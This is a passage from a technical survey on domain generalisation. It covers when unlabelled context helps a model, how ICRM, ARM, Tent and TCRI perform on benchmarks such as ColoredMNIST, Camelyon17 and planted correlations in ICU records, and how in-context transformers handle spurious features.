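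The motivating example is flow cytometry, which measures properties of individual cells in a blood sample. An expert can separate one cell type from the rest by looking at scatter plots of a patient's cells, so the unlabelled measurements must contain enough information for the task. Unlabelled examples also contain enough information in ColoredMNIST if only $p$ varies, because the agreement rate determines $p$. But the result applies to reversed environments only if the population from which the training environments are drawn includes them.

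### Three conditions for context to help

In *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023) ask when a set of unlabelled inputs $S$ from environment $E$ can improve the prediction of $Y$ from $X$. They state their conditions using conditional mutual information, $I(A;B \mid C)$, which measures how much $B$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$ when $C$ is already known and is zero if $B$ adds nothing. They also propose testing each condition by comparing two trained models, with five models in total across all the conditions.

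| Condition | Formula | Models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Context helps to predict the label | $I(S;Y \mid X) > 0$ | Label from query and context; label from query alone |
| Context helps to identify the environment | $I(E;S \mid X) > 0$ | Environment from query and context; environment from query alone |
| Environment helps to predict the label | $I(Y;E \mid X) > 0$ | Label from query and environment; label from query alone |

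The top row is the goal, and Müller and colleagues prove that it requires the other two. The context carries information about the query's label only through the environment, so the information it adds about the label cannot exceed what the environment adds about the label or what the context adds about the environment. If either amount is zero, the context is useless. If the context identifies the environment exactly, it helps whenever the environment helps. This is the case in which Gupta and colleagues expect ICRM to beat ERM.

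When the context identifies the environment only partly, it can fail to help even though both requirements hold. Müller and colleagues prove this with three environments. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 in environments A and B, and between 1 and 3 in environment C. For inputs below 1, the output is 0 in A and 1 in B. For inputs above 1, all three environments follow the same rule. Both requirements hold because a set of inputs can help distinguish C from the other two, and knowing the environment would help predict the output for inputs below 1. But the set cannot distinguish A from B, which is the only distinction that affects the prediction.

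The context is also redundant when the query alone identifies the environment. Müller and colleagues describe a classifier of magnetic resonance images in which the edge of each image identifies the brand of the scanner. An ordinary classifier can then learn a separate rule for each brand without any context. It can still learn spurious correlations, however. For example, a model that recognises a camera trap from the rocks in the background can associate that camera with the species common there, and the association may fail when the animals move.

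### Why context cannot help under covariate shift

In pure covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between environments but $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. For example, one town may have older patients than another, while patients with the same records face the same risk in both. Once the input is known, the environment adds no information about the label ($I(Y;E \mid X) = 0$), so context cannot improve on the ideal predictor that uses the input alone. Müller and colleagues contrast this with source component shift, where the environment affects both the inputs and their relation to the label.

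This result applies to ideal predictors, but a limited model can benefit from context even under pure covariate shift. Suppose the target is always $x^2$ and the model can only fit straight lines. The best line has a slope of about 2 near $x = 1$ and about 6 near $x = 3$, so a model that adjusts its line to the context will do better than one with a fixed line. Müller and colleagues warn that this kind of mismatch between model and target can make context look informative when it is not. Context can also look uninformative when it is informative, because a model with too little capacity or training data may fail to use it.

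### Tests on toy data and images

To test the conditions, Müller and colleagues used marginal transfer learning, with an average of learned features as the summary of the context.

Their first dataset is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. It has five environments, each a cloud of points in which the target rises with the input. The clouds lie along a falling line, so a regression on the pooled data slopes downwards, the wrong direction for every environment. The clouds also overlap, so a single input may belong to several of them. Models that saw one input identified its environment with 86% to 91% accuracy, depending on which environment was left out of training, and models that also received a set of 32 inputs did so with 100% accuracy.

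Müller and colleagues left out each environment in turn. With linear models, context substantially reduced the error in both the familiar environments and the one left out. Replacing the context with the true environment label reduced the error slightly more in familiar environments. Context corrects a spurious correlation here because the downward trend exists only in the pooled data. The linear models could generalize to a fifth environment because the height of the line changes steadily with the average input. More flexible models fitted the familiar environments but sometimes failed on a new one, particularly when it was at the end of the row and they had to extrapolate.

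An experiment with artificial images had a similar outcome. The task was to predict an object's size, but the correct answer was the size visible in the image plus a constant specific to the environment. The background colour gave a weak clue to the environment. A single image was enough to identify the environment only 44% to 50% of the time, while a set of 128 images was enough at least 98% of the time. Context greatly improved the predictions, including in environments left out of training.

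Context did not help on two standard image collections. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects, and Müller and colleagues left out the paintings. The style could be identified from one image with 99.7% accuracy, so four more could add almost nothing. The true environment label did not improve the classification either.

OfficeHome contains images of everyday objects in several styles, and this experiment left out the product pictures. The environment could be identified from a single image 86.2% of the time and from a set of four 98.5% of the time, so the context contained extra information about the environment. But even the true environment label did not help classify the objects. The paper's main text reverses these two conditions for OfficeHome, but the figure caption agrees with the measured accuracies.

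PACS and OfficeHome provide weaker evidence than the constructed datasets. For both, the models used fixed features from CLIP, a large image model, which made the task considerably easier and may have left little room for improvement. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of the conditions, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge, because context can improve a model's probabilities without changing its best guess.

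Meeting all three conditions in the training environments does not guarantee success elsewhere. ColoredMNIST meets them with enough images, yet an ideal ICRM model still fails after the reversal. Müller and colleagues therefore also use the context summary to detect environments unlike those in training.

### A stand-in for a missing cause

A correlation can also be useful in some environments and harmful in others when a cause of the outcome is missing from the data. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, analyse a small linear model of this situation:

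$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$$

The two causes $C_1$ and $C_2$ and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner has data on $C_2$ and $X$ but not on $C_1$. For example, $C_1$ could be an unmeasured physiological state and $X$ the result of a laboratory test that reflects it. The test result helps predict the outcome $Y$ because it carries information about $C_1$, but it does not cause $Y$.

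Least-squares regression on pooled training data can use $C_2$ alone or both covariates (input variables). The regression on both adds $C_2$ back to $X$, which gives $C_1 + \varepsilon_X$, a noisy reading of the missing cause. It multiplies this reading by a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which is higher when the test is more reliable in the training data. Zuo and Wang compare the expected squared errors of the two regressions in a new environment $e$:

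$$\Delta_e = R_e(\{C_2\}) - R_e(\{C_2, X\}) = 2\beta - \beta^2(s_X^2 - s_2^2) + \beta(2-\beta)(\mu_e - \mu_0)^2$$

Here $s_X^2$ and $s_2^2$ are the variances of $X$ and $C_2$ in the new environment, and $\mu_e$ and $\mu_0$ are the means of $C_1$ in the new environment and in the training data. Including $X$ helps when $\Delta_e$ is positive. If $C_1$ keeps its variance of 1, the difference $s_X^2 - s_2^2$ equals 1 plus the variance of $\varepsilon_X$, so unlabelled data reveal how noisy the test is. More noise makes $X$ less useful and eventually harmful.

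The last term shows that $X$ is more useful when the mean of $C_1$ moves. The regression misses the whole change without $X$, but only a fraction $1-\beta$ of it with $X$.

Zuo and Wang consider three shifts: a change in the mean of $C_1$, extra noise in $C_2$ and extra noise in $X$. The table shows their effects when the training data contain no shifts, so $\beta$ is 0.5. The mean moves by 2, and the added noise has a variance of 4.

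| Shift | Mean of $X$ | Variance of $C_2$ | Variance of $X$ | Correlation of $C_2$ and $X$ | Error using $C_2$ | Error using $C_2$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 3 | −0.58 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Higher mean of $C_1$ | 2 | 1 | 3 | −0.58 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Noise in $C_2$ | 0 | 5 | 7 | −0.85 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Noise in $X$ | 0 | 1 | 7 | −0.38 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Only noise in $X$ makes $X$ harmful, and with these numbers only when the variance of the added noise exceeds 2. Noise in $C_2$ raises both variances equally, so their difference and the benefit of $X$ stay the same. Each shift changes the covariates differently, so a learner that knows these are the only possible shifts can tell from unlabelled data whether to use $X$. Zuo and Wang found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 repetitions, where the regression on $C_2$ alone was more accurate only when $X$ was very noisy.

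Searching for an invariant predictor would not solve this problem. When the mean of $C_1$ changes, the expected outcome given $C_2$ is $C_2 + \mu_e$, which differs between environments even though $C_2$ is a cause of the outcome. Adding $X$ reduces the dependence on $\mu_e$ but does not remove it. A method that requires invariance would have to reject both covariates and predict the average outcome, which is less accurate in every environment than using $C_2$.

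### Different shifts with the same trace

The unlabelled data are no longer sufficient if $C_1$ can also become noisier. Adding noise with a variance of 4 to $C_1$ raises the variance of $X$ to 7 and changes the correlation between $X$ and $C_2$ to −0.38. Adding the same noise to $X$ gives the same two values. Because all the variables are Gaussian, the full distribution of the covariates is identical in both cases. In the laboratory example, a wider spread of test results could mean that patients differ more or that the equipment has become less reliable.

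The better predictor depends on which explanation is correct. If the patients differ more, dropping the test raises the error from 2.5 to 6.0, because the test now carries more information about the outcome. If the equipment is less reliable, dropping the test lowers the error from 2.5 to 2.0. No rule based on the unlabelled covariates can make the better choice in both environments, however many examples are available.

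Changes in the mean create the same ambiguity. If the average test result rises by 2, the patients may be sicker or the equipment may be badly calibrated. The error is again 2.5 with the test and 6.0 without it if the patients have changed, and 2.5 with the test and 2.0 without it if the equipment has.

Zuo and Wang also give conditions that rule out such cases in linear models where environments differ through changes in means and added noise. Any two changes in means that have the same effect on the average covariates must have the same effect on the average outcome. Likewise, any two additions of noise that have the same effect on the covariances among the covariates must have the same effect on their covariances with the outcome. Under these conditions, the means and covariances of the covariates determine which set of covariates predicts best. The conditions can fail only through an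 unobserved cause, because a shift in an observed variable appears in that variable itself.

The negative result applies to any learner that adapts using only unlabelled inputs, including one that adjusts every coefficient instead of choosing between two fixed regressions. When Zuo and Wang simulated both ambiguous pairs, the error of their method for choosing covariates was between those of the two regressions, because the method made each choice equally often under both shifts.

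A learner can still make a reasonable compromise if it knows how common each shift is. Suppose noise in $C_1$ and noise in $X$ are equally likely. The best prediction is then the average of the best predictions for the two cases, which gives the reading of $C_1$ a weight of 0.5 and has an expected error of 2.5. If the learner knew which variable had become noisier, it would give that reading a weight of 0.83 when the noise was in $C_1$ and 0.17 when it was in $X$, with an error of 1.83 in both cases. The learner could find the right weight from enough labelled examples in the new environment, because the examples show directly how the outcome varies with $X$.

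## What have domain generalisation benchmarks shown?

Methods that read unlabelled examples from a new environment often score higher than ERM on image benchmarks, but most of these benchmarks change the handwriting, the camera or the image quality, not the relation between any particular feature and the label. A high score on them is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle a spurious correlation. In the tests that do reverse such a relation, one of these methods did about as badly as ERM unless its training data already contained a reversal.

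### Ordinary training as the yardstick

New methods have to beat ERM, which is a strong baseline. Before 2020, papers on domain generalisation used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model, so their results were difficult to compare. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested the methods in a common framework, DomainBed, which had seven datasets, nine baseline algorithms and three rules for choosing between trained models. They found that a carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the best specialised methods across all the datasets.

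Each method has settings, such as the learning rate, that affect what it learns. Researchers train several models with different settings and keep one, so the results depend on how they choose. If they keep the model that does best in the test environment, they use labels that nobody would have in practice. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* that most of the gains on ColoredMNIST vanished in DomainBed when the choice no longer depended on the test environment.

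Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was still no method that convincingly outperformed ERM on standard benchmarks. They thought invariance methods discard too much information about the environment, and tested ICRM under DomainBed's rules to see whether it could do better.

### How ICRM scored

The main comparison uses four image datasets. FEMNIST contains handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes. Each writer is an environment, and the test set covers 35 writers who are not in the training set. Rotated MNIST contains digits rotated by 0 to 130 degrees in steps of ten. All fourteen angles appear in training, but the two largest angles have only 108 images each out of 32,292, so this dataset tests rare environments more than new ones. Camelyon17 contains tissue images with and without tumours. Three hospitals supply the training images, a fourth the validation images and a fifth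 the test images. Tiny ImageNet-C has 200 object classes, with 56 kinds of distortion in training and 22 others at test time.

Gupta and colleagues compared ICRM with ERM and with two methods that also use unlabelled test inputs, Adaptive Risk Minimisation (ARM) and Tent. ARM is a form of marginal transfer learning in which a small network summarises the context. Tent adapts a model at test time by making its predictions more confident. In this comparison, it took ten update steps on each batch and then returned to its original weights. The table gives average accuracy (%) over the test environments for each number of context images.

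| Dataset | Method | 0 images | 25 images | 50 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | ERM | 79.3 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| | ARM | 49.5 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| | Tent | 78.1 | 77.9 | 81.2 | 83.3 |
| | ICRM | 78.7 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 87.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | ERM | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| | ARM | 36.5 | 94.2 | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| | Tent | 94.1 | 88.0 | 91.9 | 94.3 |
| | ICRM | 93.6 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
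| Camelyon17 | ERM | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| | ARM | 61.2 | 59.5 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| | Tent | 67.9 | 81.8 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| | ICRM | 92.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | ERM | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| | ARM | 30.8 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| | Tent | 31.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| | ICRM | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |

On the two handwriting datasets, the results look much as the theory predicts. Without context, ICRM scores about the same as ERM. It improves with context, and nearly all of the gain comes from the first 25 images. Accuracy rises most in the hardest environments. On each method's worst FEMNIST writer, ICRM's accuracy rose from 59.8% with no context to 70.6% with 100 images, compared with 59.0% for ERM. On Rotated MNIST, ICRM's accuracy for the worst angle rose from 82.5% to 88.8%.

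ICRM was not the best method on every benchmark. On CIFAR10-C, another collection of distorted images, it averaged 71.0% with context, compared with 66.1% for ERM, but two methods that use no context averaged 72.3% and 72.8%. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, ICRM scored 57.4% without context and 60.5% with 100 images as context, while ERM scored 58.9%.

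### Where context adds nothing

ICRM's largest advantage over ERM does not depend on context at test time. On Camelyon17, ICRM scored 92.0% without context, 23 points above ERM. It scored slightly lower with context, but the drop is within the margin of error. On Tiny ImageNet-C, its lead over ERM was 6.5 points without context and 7.4 points with it.

This contradicts the ideal theory, in which ICRM without context makes the same predictions as ERM. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with contexts helps the network find features that ERM misses. ICRM also has a transformer on top of the image network, which could help by itself, so they trained an ERM model with the same architecture but no context. They also trained a variant of ICRM on contexts that mixed images from all the training environments, so that the context gave no information about the query's environment. The table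 compares average accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM with transformer | Mixed contexts, 0 images | Mixed contexts, 100 images | ICRM, 0 images | ICRM, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 77.4 | 77.6 | 80.9 | 78.7 | 87.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.3 | 88.9 | 92.7 | 93.6 | 96.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 50.1 | 92.9 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 90.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 29.7 | 38.4 | 39.3 | 38.3 | 39.2 |

The transformer alone does not explain the gains, although its score of 50.1% on Camelyon17 is no better than chance, so that model may have failed to learn anything useful. The results with mixed contexts are more informative. On the handwriting datasets, mixing the environments lowers ICRM's score by between 3 and 7 points, which suggests that it normally learns to recognise a writer or an angle. Mixing makes no difference on Camelyon17 and Tiny ImageNet-C, so any gains there do not come from learning to identify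 a hospital or a distortion.

One explanation, from Gupta and colleagues, is that the model benefits from comparing the query with images of the same or related classes. A mixed context would then work just as well, provided the classes are equally common in every environment. They also looked at which context images the transformer weighted most. For a picture of a bullet train, one part of the network gave the most weight to another bullet train and the second most to a pizza. A few examples like this cannot show how the network used its context.

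The variant trained with mixed contexts also improved when it had a context, from 88.9% to 92.7% on Rotated MNIST, though an ideal model with that training would not have used it. The network may have predicted poorly without a context because, in a training sequence of 100 images, only one prediction has an empty context. ARM shows the same weakness much more strongly, scoring 36.5% on the same dataset without context and 95.5% with it. An improvement with longer contexts is therefore weak evidence that a model has identified its environment, and comparing the model with a variant trained on mixed contexts is a better test.

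### When adaptation destroys a model

On Camelyon17, 100 images raised Tent's accuracy from 67.9% to 89.4%, about level with ICRM. On Tiny ImageNet-C, its accuracy fell from 31.7% to 1.6% with 25 images and never recovered. Guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5%. On ImageNet-R, Tent fell from 58.9% to 10.1%, and was still at 13.0% with 100 images.

Tent's push towards confident predictions probably did not cause its drop in accuracy. Gupta and colleagues also tested a simpler method that changes only batch normalisation, a step in which the network rescales its internal signals using their mean and variance. It replaces the means and variances from training with those of the test batch. Its accuracy fell to 1.7% on Tiny ImageNet-C and 9.9% on ImageNet-R with 25 images, almost exactly as far as that of Tent, which also normalises by the test batch. Both datasets have 200 classes, so a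 batch of 100 images cannot contain them all and may give a poor estimate of the means and variances, though the experiments do not isolate the cause of the drop.

These collapses show that a method that adapts can lose far more than it gains, even when no spurious correlation is involved. An average over several benchmarks would hide the loss. ICRM had no comparable failure on any of the six datasets.

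### Could these benchmarks expose the failure?

None of the six datasets was designed to reverse the correlation between a feature and the label. Gupta and colleagues describe them as examples of diversity shift, where the test inputs look different from the training inputs. Rotated MNIST uses the same test digits at every angle, so the angle does not predict the digit. Each distortion in Tiny ImageNet-C affects objects of every class, so a blurred image is no more likely to show a volleyball than a school bus. Differences between the hospitals in Camelyon17 and between the writers in FEMNIST may well create accidental correlations with the label, but nobody planted or measured any for this comparison.

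The relation between inputs and labels can still change between environments. One writer's "1" may look like another's lower-case "l", so the correct label for the same stroke depends on who wrote it. This is why context helps on FEMNIST. The context and the query come from the same writer, so what a model learns about that writer's habits from the context also holds for the query and improves its score.

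The same scoring would reward a model for relying on a fragile correlation, such as one between tumours and an ink mark that the fifth hospital in Camelyon17 happened to use. The ICRM experiments could not detect this problem because they included no queries from after a hospital had changed its routine. They also could not detect misidentified environments, since they had no test environment where a familiar correlation fails.

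### ARM on ColoredMNIST

ColoredMNIST has the necessary reversal, and ARM has been tested on it. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) used a version of DomainBed to compare ARM and ERM with several other methods. They trained each method on two of the three ColoredMNIST environments, in which colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, and tested it on the third. The results for the existing methods closely match those of DomainBed.

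Shape matches the label 75% of the time in every environment, so the scores of ideal predictors are easy to work out. ERM uses only the pooled training data. When the pool includes the reversed environment, colour matches the label about half the time, and the best guess follows shape. An ideal predictor that uses context can do better, because it can infer from the context whether its environment resembles the reversed one.

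| Test environment | Colour matches label in pooled training data | Ideal ERM | Ideal context reader | ERM, measured | ARM, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 75% | 90% | 71.8% | 81.9% |
| 80% | 50% | 75% | 80% | 72.8% | 74.5% |
| Reversed | 85% | 10% | 10% | 10.0% | 10.2% |

ARM's score of 81.9% in the 90% environment is good evidence that it used colour, because a predictor that relies on shape alone has an expected accuracy of at most 75%. ARM had been trained on one ordinary and one reversed environment, and the context apparently helped it apply the right rule. In the 80% environment, the advantage was too small to tell whether it came from colour.

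In the reversed environment, ARM was wrong nine times out of ten. The calculation for ICRM predicted the same failure for the same reason, which is that both training environments linked red with label 1. ARM compresses its context into a summary, while ICRM reads individual examples, so this result does not prove that ICRM would fail in the same way. But the problem lies in the training data, and reading individual examples would not remove it.

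ARM looks better on average, with 55.6% accuracy over the three environments against 51.5% for ERM. But Salaudeen and Koyejo point out that nearly all of the difference comes from the 90% environment. The lowest accuracy across environments barely changed. They argue that researchers should report the worst case, because the average can rise even when the failure that motivated the research has not improved.

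Salaudeen and Koyejo's method, TCRI, learns one set of features meant to hold in every environment and another specific to each environment. A penalty keeps the two sets independent given the label, and only the general features are used for prediction. The better version of TCRI scored 54.7%, 60.1% and 53.0% in the three environments. Accuracy no longer collapsed after the reversal, but a predictor that used shape well would score 75% in every environment, and a coin toss would score 50%. Salaudeen and Koyejo take the small differences between environments as a sign that the method uses general information, but a method that had learned very little would also produce similar scores across environments.

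### Adding a reversed environment to training

If the training environments determine whether a context reader can handle a reversal, changing those environments should change the result. Salaudeen and Koyejo tried this in an appendix. They added one environment to ColoredMNIST and again tested the methods in each environment after training on the others. In the added environment, colour matched the label 70% of the time in one version, which weakens the familiar correlation without reversing it, and 20% of the time in the other.

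The table shows accuracy in the original reversed environment, where colour matches the label 10% of the time. GroupDRO here minimises the loss on the training environment where it is highest. Unlike in the previous comparison, the researchers chose each method's settings using labelled data from the test environment, so all the scores are higher than a user without those labels could expect.

| Training environments | ERM | ARM | GroupDRO | TCRI |
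|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 26.5% | 24.2% | 26.0% | 56.4% |
| 90%, 80% and 70% | 16.3% | 14.0% | 36.4% | 49.9% |
| 90%, 80% and 20% | 52.6% | 64.7% | 71.4% | 65.4% |

Adding a training environment with the usual correlation, where colour matches the label 70% of the time, did not help ERM or ARM. Adding one with a reversed correlation, where colour matches 20% of the time, raised ARM's accuracy by about 40 points and ERM's by 26. Pooling the training data explains much of this difference. Colour matches the label in 80% of the pooled data when the 70% environment is added, so it still predicts the label better than shape does. Adding the 20% environment instead lowers the match to 63%, so an ideal ERM model would switch to shape and score 75%.

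A model that made ideal use of context would do better. In the reversed environment, shape and colour agree on 30% of images, close to the 35% in the added training environment and far from the 65% or more in the other two. The model should therefore detect the reversal, apply the opposite colour rule and reach 90%. ARM reached 64.7%, which is below both what shape alone could give and the result for GroupDRO, which does not use context. The added environment clearly helped, but there is no sign that ARM used context to benefit from colour.

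ARM did not do better in the ordinary environments either. With the 20% environment in training, it scored 67.5% in the 90% environment, compared with 81.6% in the original setup when settings were chosen the same way. It is unclear why the extra variety lowered its score by about 14 points. One possibility is that two opposite rules are easier to learn from two clearly different environments than from three. Each score comes from three trials, so the numbers are rough at best. Still, the gap between the ideal context reader and ARM is large enough to suggest that suitable training environments are necessary but do not guarantee that a network will learn to use them.

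### Why ERM does well on many benchmarks

ERM does as well as specialised methods on most benchmarks, even though it should do badly when spurious correlations change. Salaudeen and Koyejo suggest that the benchmarks are the reason. They draw on earlier theory to argue that ERM can have the best worst-case performance when the test environment is a mixture of the training environments.

ColoredMNIST has three environments, in which colour matches the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of images. If we draw seven eighths of our images from the 90% environment and the rest from the 10% environment, colour matches the label in 80% of them, so the 80% environment is a mixture of the other two. The loss on a mixture is the weighted average of the losses on its parts, so a predictor that does well in the 90% and 10% environments must also do well in the 80% environment. But no mixture of the 90% and 80%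 environments has a match rate as low as 10%, so doing well in those two does not guarantee doing well in the 10% environment.

If a benchmark's test environments are mixtures of its training environments, a predictor that does well in every training environment will also do well in the test environments. A good score therefore would not show that the predictor had avoided spurious features. The benchmark may still be useful, since users often face new combinations of familiar conditions.

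Salaudeen and Koyejo infer from ERM's strong performance that the popular benchmarks have this defect, and they support the inference with ColoredMNIST, where they can control the correlation. This is not proof, since ERM could also do well on photographs because networks pre-trained on millions of images already have good features, or because the specialised methods are difficult to train. Settling the question for a given benchmark would require measuring how its features relate to its labels in each environment.

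To expose reliance on colour, a test needs an environment where colour predicts the label clearly less well than the stable feature, shape. An environment outside the range of the training data may not meet this condition. If colour matched the label 99% of the time, the environment would be outside the range of the 80% and 90% training environments, but a predictor that relied on colour would do better there than in training. If the match dropped to 70%, following colour would be only five points less accurate than following shape, and a noisy experiment might miss the difference. At 10%, the difference is 65 points. The test should also report how a predictor that used only the stable feature would score.

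### Reversals in photographs and paintings

Coloured digits are a very simple test, so Salaudeen and Koyejo also built reversals from more natural images. They divided the objects in PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, into two classes. One class had dogs, guitars, houses and people, and the other had elephants, giraffes and horses. In one environment, the first class came from cartoons and the second from paintings. In another, they swapped the styles. A third environment had photographs of both classes.

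A model trained on the photographs and one mixed environment could learn to tell the classes apart by style, and would then be wrong in the other mixed environment. ERM scored 31.2% and 42.8% in the two mixed environments, worse than guessing, but 97.6% on the photographs. ARM scored 34.1%, 43.8% and 96.5% respectively. In a similar construction from VLCS, which combines several collections of photographs, ERM scored 37.9% and 47.1% in the mixed environments and ARM scored 33.4% and 44.7%. The context did not protect ARM from this error. As in ColoredMNIST, its training data linked style and class in only one direction.

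One version of TCRI scored 62.8%, 62.3% and 65.0% in three environments of PACS images. These similar scores suggest a stable predictor, but a model that gives every image the more common label might also produce them. IRM, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, also scored 62.8% in the first environment when the researchers chose its settings using test data. Two such different methods would be unlikely to get the same score unless they made nearly the same predictions. A worst-case score should therefore be reported alongside the score of a model that ignores its input, because a useless model can also have stable scores.

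### Planted correlations in hospital records

Zhang and colleagues tested a more realistic case in 2021. Using data on 30,680 patients in intensive care units across the United States, they predicted from the first 48 hours whether a patient would die in hospital. They grouped the hospitals by region, trained models on the Midwest, West and Northeast, and tested them on the South. None of the eight methods they compared uses a context, but the study includes a model that shows what perfect adaptation to a test environment would look like.

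The natural differences between regions were a poor test of generalisation. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. An ERM model trained on the other regions scored 0.879 in the South, and a model trained on patients from the South scored 0.852. If local training data offer no advantage, the test environment is probably not very different from the training environments, and testing there could not show that any method generalises better. On chest X-rays, local training data did help. For pneumonia, an ERM model trained on two American collections scored 0.718 on images from a hospital outside the United States, while a model trained on that hospital's images scored 0.841.

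Zhang and colleagues then planted spurious features in the intensive care records. In one experiment, they added a column that copied the outcome but was sometimes wrong. In the most extreme version, the column was right for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three training regions and for only 10% in the South. Such a column could represent a local recording habit that follows the outcome closely in some hospitals and runs against it in others. They also varied the strength of the correlation in training:

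| Column matches outcome in training | ERM | Best specialised method | ERM without the column | Model trained on the South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 90%, 80% | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.879 | 0.963 |
| 80%, 70%, 60% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.879 | 0.963 |
| 60%, 50%, 40% | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.879 | 0.963 |

When the column was strongly correlated with the label in training, ERM did much worse than guessing. The specialised methods helped a little but still performed far below a model trained without the column. When the column matched the label in about half of the training records, ERM learned to ignore it and lost almost no performance.

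The model trained on the South scored highest by relying on the planted column. The column was usually wrong there, so the model learned to predict the opposite of what the column indicated. Used alone, this rule gives an AUROC of 0.9 when the column is wrong 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call the model an oracle because it has labelled data from the test environment, but they warn that it would transfer very poorly. In a region where the column was right 90% of the time, the same rule would give an AUROC of 0.1.

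This oracle is the environment risk minimiser that ICRM is designed to approximate from context. Given enough information about the South, an ideal context reader would also reverse the relation it assumes between the column and the outcome, and would outscore the model that ignores the column by 0.963 to 0.879. This would be a success on the benchmark, but whether it is a real improvement depends on how long the new relation lasts, which the test set cannot show.

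In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed records so that 80% of the men and 5% of the women in the Midwest data died, with smaller gaps in the other training regions. In the test region, 10% of the men and 50% of the women died. ERM scored 0.766 without the patient's sex and 0.652 with it. Including this spurious feature also made the model less fair, with larger differences between men and women in its errors. The oracle scored 0.886 without the feature and 0.896 with it. A model that adapted to the test region would therefore do better by using a patient's sex, although the experimenters had created the difference in death rates by deleting records.

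More variety in the training regions helped, as it did on ColoredMNIST. In another experiment, the researchers added noise to each patient's weight at admission and shifted it according to the outcome, in one direction in the training regions and in the opposite direction in the South. ERM scored 0.388 when the shift averaged 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in the three training regions, and 0.556 when it averaged 0, 1 and 2, which gives the same overall average. Including a region with an average shift of 0, where the feature carried no extra information, made it easier to recognise the correlation as unstable.

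How the final model was selected mattered almost as much as how it was trained. The scores in the table come from models that did best on held-out patients from the training regions. When Zhang and colleagues instead selected the model that did best in a separate environment where the planted column was right half the time, ERM's score in the most extreme version rose from 0.305 to 0.678. This gain was larger than any specialised method's gain over ERM.

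### Aligning the inputs of the new environment

More recent work has used unlabelled test inputs for training. In unsupervised domain adaptation, a learner has labelled data from one or more source environments and unlabelled data from the target environment, and adjusts its weights to suit the target. Alignment methods look for features that have the same distribution in source and target, while pseudo-labelling methods use a model to label the target inputs and then train on those labels. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports that both of these common approaches often perform poorly when the source data contain spurious correlations or when there are few target inputs.

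ColoredMNIST shows why alignment can fail. If the labels are equally common, half the images are red in every environment, so a representation that keeps only colour is perfectly aligned. A representation that keeps both colour and shape is not perfectly aligned, because the two agree on about 70% of images in training and 30% after the reversal. Alignment therefore favours keeping only one of them. The labelled data come only from environments where colour predicts the label better than shape does, so the learner will keep colour and drop shape, the feature it needs.

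Pseudo-labels have a more obvious problem, which is that they repeat the model's own mistakes. A model that has learned to rely on colour in the two ordinary environments mislabels about 90% of images in the reversed one. Training on these labels reinforces the error, and adding more unlabelled images makes it worse. Tent could fail in a similar way, since it makes a model more confident in the predictions it already favours.

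Kim and colleagues propose a method for preparing a classifier for several possible targets at once. They estimate how labels depend on features in each source, then train the classifier for the worst case over both mixtures of these estimates and small changes to the target inputs. If the data come from a single source without natural groups, they draw random subsamples and treat each as a source. They tested the method on standard digit collections, ColoredMNIST, Waterbirds and celebrity photographs, and report that it consistently outperformed strong existing methods, particularly when target inputs were scarce.

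The design still depends on what the sources contain. A mixture of environments where colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time cannot produce a match of 10%, so preparing for the worst mixture does not prepare a classifier for that reversal. Large random subsamples add little variety. In Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of training images, most random samples of 500 would have a match between 94% and 96%. Smaller samples would vary more, but each would give a noisier estimate of how the labels depend on the features.

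## Do transformers trained to classify in context rely on spurious features?

Transformers trained in the usual way on labelled sequences rely on spurious features, and if every sequence poses the same task, they also largely ignore their context. Harutyunyan and colleagues found changes to training that correct both problems for the spurious feature present in training. But the corrected models failed on almost every minority example when tested with a stronger spurious feature of a new kind.

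Labelled examples show a correlation more directly than unlabelled ones do, but they do not show whether it will hold for the query.

### Training on a single task

Harutyunyan and colleagues began with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They used DINOv2, a pre-trained image network whose weights they left fixed, to convert each image into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. They then trained a transformer with 80 million parameters on two million sequences of embeddings and labels. Each sequence had 512 labelled examples, split evenly between the classes. In each class, 10% were minority examples, so a sequence held about 25 waterbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water.

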